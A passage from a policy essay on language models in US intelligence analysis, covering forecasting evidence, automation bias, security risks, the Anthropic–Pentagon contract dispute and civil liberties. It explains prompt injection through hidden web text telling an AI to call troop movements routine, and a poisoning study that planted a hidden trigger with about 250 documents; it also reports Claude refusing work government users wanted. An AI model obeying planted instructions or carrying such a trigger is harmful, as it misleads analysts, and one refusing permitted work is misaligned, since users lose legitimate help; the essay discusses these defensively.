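The CSIS work dates from early 2025, and its results for particular models are out of date. It also tested the models' advice on what a government should do, whereas analysts have to predict government actions. But a model that treats restraint as the normal choice for Russia or China may also underestimate the chance that either will attack. An agency would need to test for this, because CSIS did not.

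*Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest forecast, that models appear on track to automate strategic analysis. It imagines "CIA analysts in a data-center", with models combining satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents into one system that officials can question. The paper includes an uplift study, which measures how much a tool improves people's performance, but describes it as preliminary, and the forecast goes far beyond it. The proposed system also suits some questions better than others. More data will help to find Norland's bridging equipment, but it may not show whether Norland will attack before June, because the president may not have decided yet.

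SCSP's negative conclusion about questions of that second sort dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. To find out whether they can now forecast such events, someone would have to give models and experienced analysts the same open questions on the same day and score both. Comparing scores from different sets of questions proves little, because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the forecaster's skill.

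### Whether a reviewer would notice a mistake

Officials usually answer doubts about accuracy by promising that a person will review the output. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, made a version of this promise about the agency's planned AI coworkers. Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt.

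In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study for Georgetown's CSET, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita looked for such bias in accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus cockpits, and military air defenses. They found that the US Army's practice with the Patriot missile system leaned toward trusting the machine, while the Navy's practice with its AEGIS ships leaned toward trusting the crew. They concluded that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent every error. Organizations can reduce automation bias, they found, but mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

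Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. He studied four cases, including the Patriot units that fired on friendly forces in 2003 and the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that in each case, senior procurement officials and contractors made software choices that were central to the risk of an accident. But such cases are hard to interpret. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, use the Vincennes as an example of people trusting a machine too little. By their account, the ship's system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew overrode it. If Ding is right, warning analysts to stay alert will do less good than letting them help design the tool.

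Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After the algorithm's advice, the probability of switching was 19 percent for those least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those with moderate familiarity, and 22 percent for the most familiar. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. But the results suggest that a little familiarity with AI makes people more willing to defer to it, which is a risk for an agency that gives all its staff a chatbot and only an hour of training.

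In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, which a careful look would identify, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right, against 9.0 percent for the public. When the algorithm was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

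Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct in practice rounds compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who can see the answer for themselves need advice less. The statistical analysis adjusted for this gap, but not for every other difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets also rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in about 44 percent of trials compared with 45 percent.

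Because these experiments concern people, their findings should still apply as models change. But it is unclear how well they carry over to intelligence analysis. A cadet looked at a picture and received a one-word recommendation, whereas an analyst receives several well-written paragraphs with citations and may have no detail as decisive as the shape of a wing to check them against. She would probably find a wrong answer harder to reject, but neither experiment tested that.

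Better models may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has checked 99 sound summaries has little reason to expect an error in the next one. As models improve, the total number of mistakes may well fall, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them.

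Training does seem to help with narrower tasks. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on 32 intelligence analysts, recruited through a laboratory at North Carolina State University, who made 2,544 judgments about whether an image was real or AI-generated. They were better at telling the two apart after training. This gives some support to Pfaff's fourth remedy and, unlike most of the evidence, comes from working analysts, but spotting a fake image is a very different task from spotting a bad inference.

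### When every analyst asks the same model

Agencies have long relied on several analysts studying the same problem separately. Suppose three analysts each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong about Norland, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6 percent, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 percent. The majority therefore has about a 10 percent chance of being wrong, about half that of a single analyst.

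Now suppose all three analysts put the question to the same model, which is also wrong 20 percent of the time, and repeat its answer. The majority is then wrong 20 percent of the time. The official who receives the paper sees that three analysts agree and has no way to know that all three answers came from one model. This narrowing of views when many analysts rely on the same model is called homogenization.

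In the same example, a shared model that is wrong only 10 percent of the time does about as well as a majority vote of the three independent analysts, and a more accurate model does better. Homogenization is therefore a weaker argument against a model that is much better than an analyst than against one that is only as good. But independent analysts also disagree openly, and officials can learn from a dissent that the question is harder than it looks. With one shared model, officials lose that warning even when the average accuracy is the same.

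Even without a shared model, analysts are not fully independent, because they read the same reports and attend the same meetings. In 2002, most American agencies reached the same wrong conclusion about Iraq's weapons. The effect of a shared model therefore depends on how much it reduces disagreement among analysts who already agree too much.

Using several models, as Pfaff suggests, should help if their mistakes differ. The CSIS results are a reason to check this first, because all the models in that test leaned the same way on which countries should escalate. Consulting several of them would have repeated the slant. Analysts would keep more of their independence if they wrote down their own view before consulting any model, but this would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

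### What nobody has tested in public

Public tests of work close to all-source analysis are few and small. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested whether a model could piece together an adversary's plot from three collections of field reports, some relevant and some not. A major limit was how much text the model could take in before it lost track, and models have since become much better at this. *SmartBook* (2023) tested situation reports drafted by AI, and its analyst participants were ten military personnel with one to ten years of experience writing intelligence reports.

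No public study appears to have given analysts real classified reporting, with its gaps, secondhand sources and planted lies, and compared their judgments with and without an LLM. Nor does anyone seem to have followed junior analysts for several years to see whether those who used a model learned less. The second gap matters because analysts may develop judgment through practice. In the unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Practice may explain the difference, or the unit may have promoted its best forecasters. If practice explains it, an agency that gives junior analysts' work to a model may not discover that their judgment has suffered until its current senior analysts retire.

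Agencies could fill some of the gaps in the evidence themselves. They have the old reporting and know how events turned out, so they could give past cases to two groups of analysts, one with a model and one without. They could also put a few errors in the model's drafts to see which analysts catch them. But if a model was trained after an event, its training data may include the outcome. A fair test of forecasting therefore needs questions that are still open, and the agency has to wait for the answers.

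## Security, outside suppliers and civil liberties

A model could do well in such tests and still cause trouble for an agency. An adversary might extract secrets from it or secretly give it instructions. The company that makes it might restrict its use or get into a dispute with the government. Civil liberties groups add that software that reads foreigners' messages can read Americans' messages just as easily.

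### Leaks, planted instructions and poisoned data

Agencies share secrets only with people who need them for their work, which limits what one careless or disloyal employee can give away. The analyst on the Norland case may read the report about the cousin in the ministry, but a colleague with the same clearance who covers shipping may not.

A language model can break this barrier if developers train it on both analysts' files. Training turns text into billions of numbers, and nobody can mark some of them as off limits to the shipping analyst. If he asks the right question, the model may repeat what the source in the capital reported. It is safer to keep secrets out of training and use a search program that checks each user's permissions before fetching files for the model. Microsoft did something like this in 2024, when it put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American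 intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg that the model could read files but not learn from them.

Limiting which reports a model can retrieve doesn't always protect a source. The Norland analyst may have permission to read twenty reports, none of which identifies the source, but a model that combines details from all twenty can identify him. The summary then needs tighter protection than any of the reports, so software that copies the strictest marking among them will leave it underprotected.

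Prompt injection is harder to stop. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model may follow them. Norland's spies could add a line in white type to the newspaper's web page, instructing any AI that reads it to describe the troop movements as routine. The analyst would see only a notice about road closures. This works because the model receives her question and the documents as a single sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate the problem and advised them to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

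An isolated network prevents some of the harm. A model with no internet connection cannot send secrets to Norland, and outsiders cannot question it. But an intelligence agency's job is to collect foreign material, and planted text comes in with the intercepted emails and copied hard drives. That text can still slant a summary, and it could do more damage through an AI agent with permission to edit files or message colleagues.

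Isolation protects even less against poisoned training data, because the data is corrupted before the model reaches the network. In May 2025, NSA and its American and allied partners published guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. They warned that an attacker can buy an expired web address that a training dataset still links to and change the content there. They advised developers to track where data came from and use digital signatures to detect changes.

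Later that year, researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data could give it a hidden trigger. Larger models, trained on much more text, needed no more documents than small ones. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Training a model to make subtle errors about one country would probably be harder, but testers would also have more trouble noticing those errors.

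Hackers have already breached one system that analysts use. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed on November 24 that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had found a breach of a system for analyzing open-source material. It cited a source who said the hack did not involve classified networks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the disruption was over.

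The attackers may have used AI themselves. The Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* cites a Nextgov report that they were believed to have used ARTEX, an automated hacking tool, and that NGA was affected at the same time. The tool is Chinese-made and built around a language model, but neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed its use or named a culprit, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026). No one had published how the hackers got in, so the breach is not evidence that an agency's own chatbot leaked anything.

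Even an unclassified chatbot needs protection. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns American priorities and blind spots "without ever touching a classified file." Stored chatbot conversations would reveal more than a list of search terms, because analysts tell a chatbot what they want to know and why.

Supporters of adoption can reply that people also carry secrets across barriers, and that an agency can log everything a model fetches but not everything an employee remembers. Staff who have no approved tool may also paste work into a public one. These are good reasons to give staff a chatbot with limited permissions, but weaker reasons to train one model on everything the agency knows or to let an agent act on foreign documents without a person's approval.

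### From bans to special terms

Several leading AI companies used to restrict military work but lifted most of those restrictions within about a year. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. Microsoft introduced its isolated version of GPT-4 in May. In June Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy letting selected government agencies use its model, Claude, to analyze foreign intelligence. Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November, although its general terms still barred military use and espionage. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI.

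Anthropic went further than most in working with the government, but it kept some limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the details. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

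An analyst asking Claude about Norland would have come nowhere near either limit. She could still lose the tool in a dispute about them.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bars. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

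Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Hegseth held that the law and the chain of command already set the limits, and that no company should have a veto over military operations. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

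Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract draft.

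Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin ruled for the company on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A procurement law on sabotage by adversaries | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
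| Risk from Claude | No greater than from any other "black box" model | "Ample support" for finding a security risk |
| Government's motive | To punish a critic | To obtain a contract term it saw as essential |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Pentagon may keep excluding Claude |

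Much of the argument was about what Anthropic could do to a model already in government hands. Michael had written that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But by the time of Lin's ruling, the government no longer disputed that once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what users asked. The company's two bars were therefore written terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

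The D.C. Circuit majority had a better point about restrictions inside the model. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and Claude had more than once declined work that government users wanted. In one case, Lin noted, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. A model trained to avoid chemical weapons might also refuse to summarize an intercept about Norland's nerve gas for an intelligence analyst. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and agencies can test for refusals before they buy.

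The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the government's judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. She and Judge Gregory Katsas left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had already criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses." Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but objected to its punishing one for criticizing the government.

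The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On November 20, Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision is known as of early December.

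### What agencies lose when a supplier goes

The dispute has already affected intelligence work. Some parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). NSA is especially exposed to the dispute because, unlike the CIA, it is part of the Department of War.

Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. He said users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster.

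One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied, and said that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's setup, which did not allow AI agents or connect the model to email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Early in March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement did not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as NSA, and that serving them would require a change to the contract. He also said the revised terms barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The two sides can amend the exclusion at any time, and by August NSA was in talks with leading developers. A Pentagon contract would not set the terms for the CIA.

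Trump tried to make agencies less dependent on any one supplier through NSPM-11. The White House text requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance National Security Presidential Memo NSPM 11*. Agencies can get a waiver of up to a year for essential work.

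The ban on remote shutdown addresses a power that Anthropic turned out not to have over Claude. It matters more for services that run on a company's own computers. But neither the ban nor the clause on ending contracts requires a company to sell the government its next model, and without replacement a model soon becomes outdated. The contract clause could even add to the problem, because analysts lose a leading developer's tools if it keeps a limit the government dislikes. Nguyen and Horowitz ask how the country benefits from that in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

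Buying from several companies is the better protection, and it also gives analysts the second opinions that Pfaff recommends. But an agency that has spent a year measuring one model's errors has to start again when it replaces that model, because the old error rate doesn't apply to the new one.

### Cheap analysis and Americans' data

American intelligence agencies hold a great deal of information about Americans. They collect some of it by accident while listening to foreigners, and buy some from data brokers, which sell records such as the locations of people's phones. A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that such purchases can reveal sensitive details that once required targeted collection.

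People used to have some protection from surveillance because analysts had limited time. A year of phone locations from one city would show who visited a clinic, a mosque or a union office, but an analyst had to go through the records. A language model can help match the records to names and social media posts, read the posts and write a paragraph about each person. Amodei made much the same argument to the Pentagon.

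The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, has long argued that agencies should need a warrant to get such data from brokers if they would need one to demand it from a phone company. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a brief in support of Anthropic in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

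EPIC, a privacy group, focuses on the safeguards that disappeared with NSM-25. It criticizes NSPM-11 for telling agencies to respect privacy without explaining how. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and liberties of American "citizens," because the law also protects many noncitizens in the United States.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how agencies use these models. People who never learn that a model summarized their messages cannot challenge that use in court. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board partly to oversee agencies on the public's behalf, but in January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

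Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. This also sweeps in messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. In 2024 the House rejected a proposal, on a tied vote, to require a warrant before officials search the data for information about an American. Congress then renewed the law with tighter rules for FBI searches, but only until April 2026, so the rules now in force depend on what Congress has done since.

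These rules apply most clearly when an official types in an American's name, phone number or email address. It is less clear whether they apply when a language model does the searching. An analyst might ask who has been advising Norland's president on sanctions, and the model might name a lawyer in Chicago and summarize his messages, even though she never searched for him. To keep the safeguard from depending on how she words her question, agencies could treat the model's own searches as searches of Americans' data, or have it hide Americans' names until a supervisor approves.

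Officials answer that the law already forbids what critics fear. They can point to NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance and to the human approval that Kosiba described at NSA. Congressional committees and inspectors general can also examine secret programs that the public cannot. Software could help them by checking every search for signs of abuse, while a human auditor checks only a sample.

This is a good answer to the charge that agencies will ignore the law, if one trusts the people applying it, but a poor answer to concerns about purchased data. Agencies maintain that they can lawfully buy much of this data without a warrant, so a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't stop them from buying it. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the limits on domestic surveillance into law instead of leaving them to the executive branch. Horowitz, a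 former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in NSPM-11 but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out responsibly. Congress could also settle the question that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, since a limit in law would bind every agency, whichever company's model it used.

### What Israel's systems show

Critics often cite Israel's war in Gaza as a warning. In November 2023 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the army used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb. In April 2024 the magazine described another system, Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike,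 despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

The army denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the army's records.

As the reports describe them, neither system was a large language model. They sorted buildings and people for attack, a much narrower task than judging what a government intends, and their mistakes could kill within hours. If the officers' account is right, the 20-second reviews are still relevant to analysis, because they suggest that a person's approval means little when commanders want more output than people can check. An all-source analyst has colleagues who review her draft and usually has more time, but a manager who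 expected ten machine-drafted papers a day could take away much of that time.

In March 2025 +972 and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to NSA, was training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Arabic conversations, many of them between Palestinians in the occupied territories. Officers would be able to ask the model about people in the collection. It was unclear whether the unit had put the model into use, and the army would not discuss the details. A source told the reporters that earlier, smaller models had helped officers track human rights activists and watch for Palestinian construction in the West Bank.

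An intelligence service wanted a language model for mass surveillance in a territory whose residents have few of the legal protections that Americans have. American civil liberties groups fear this use, but the case is not evidence that an American agency plans it.

After The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company investigated and found evidence for parts of the report. In September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, saying it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Civil liberties groups can cite this as a check that worked when the government's own rules did not stop the practice, although it came late and only because journalists had found out what the unit was doing. The Pentagon sees a company's ability to switch off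 an intelligence service's tools as the danger of relying on outside suppliers.
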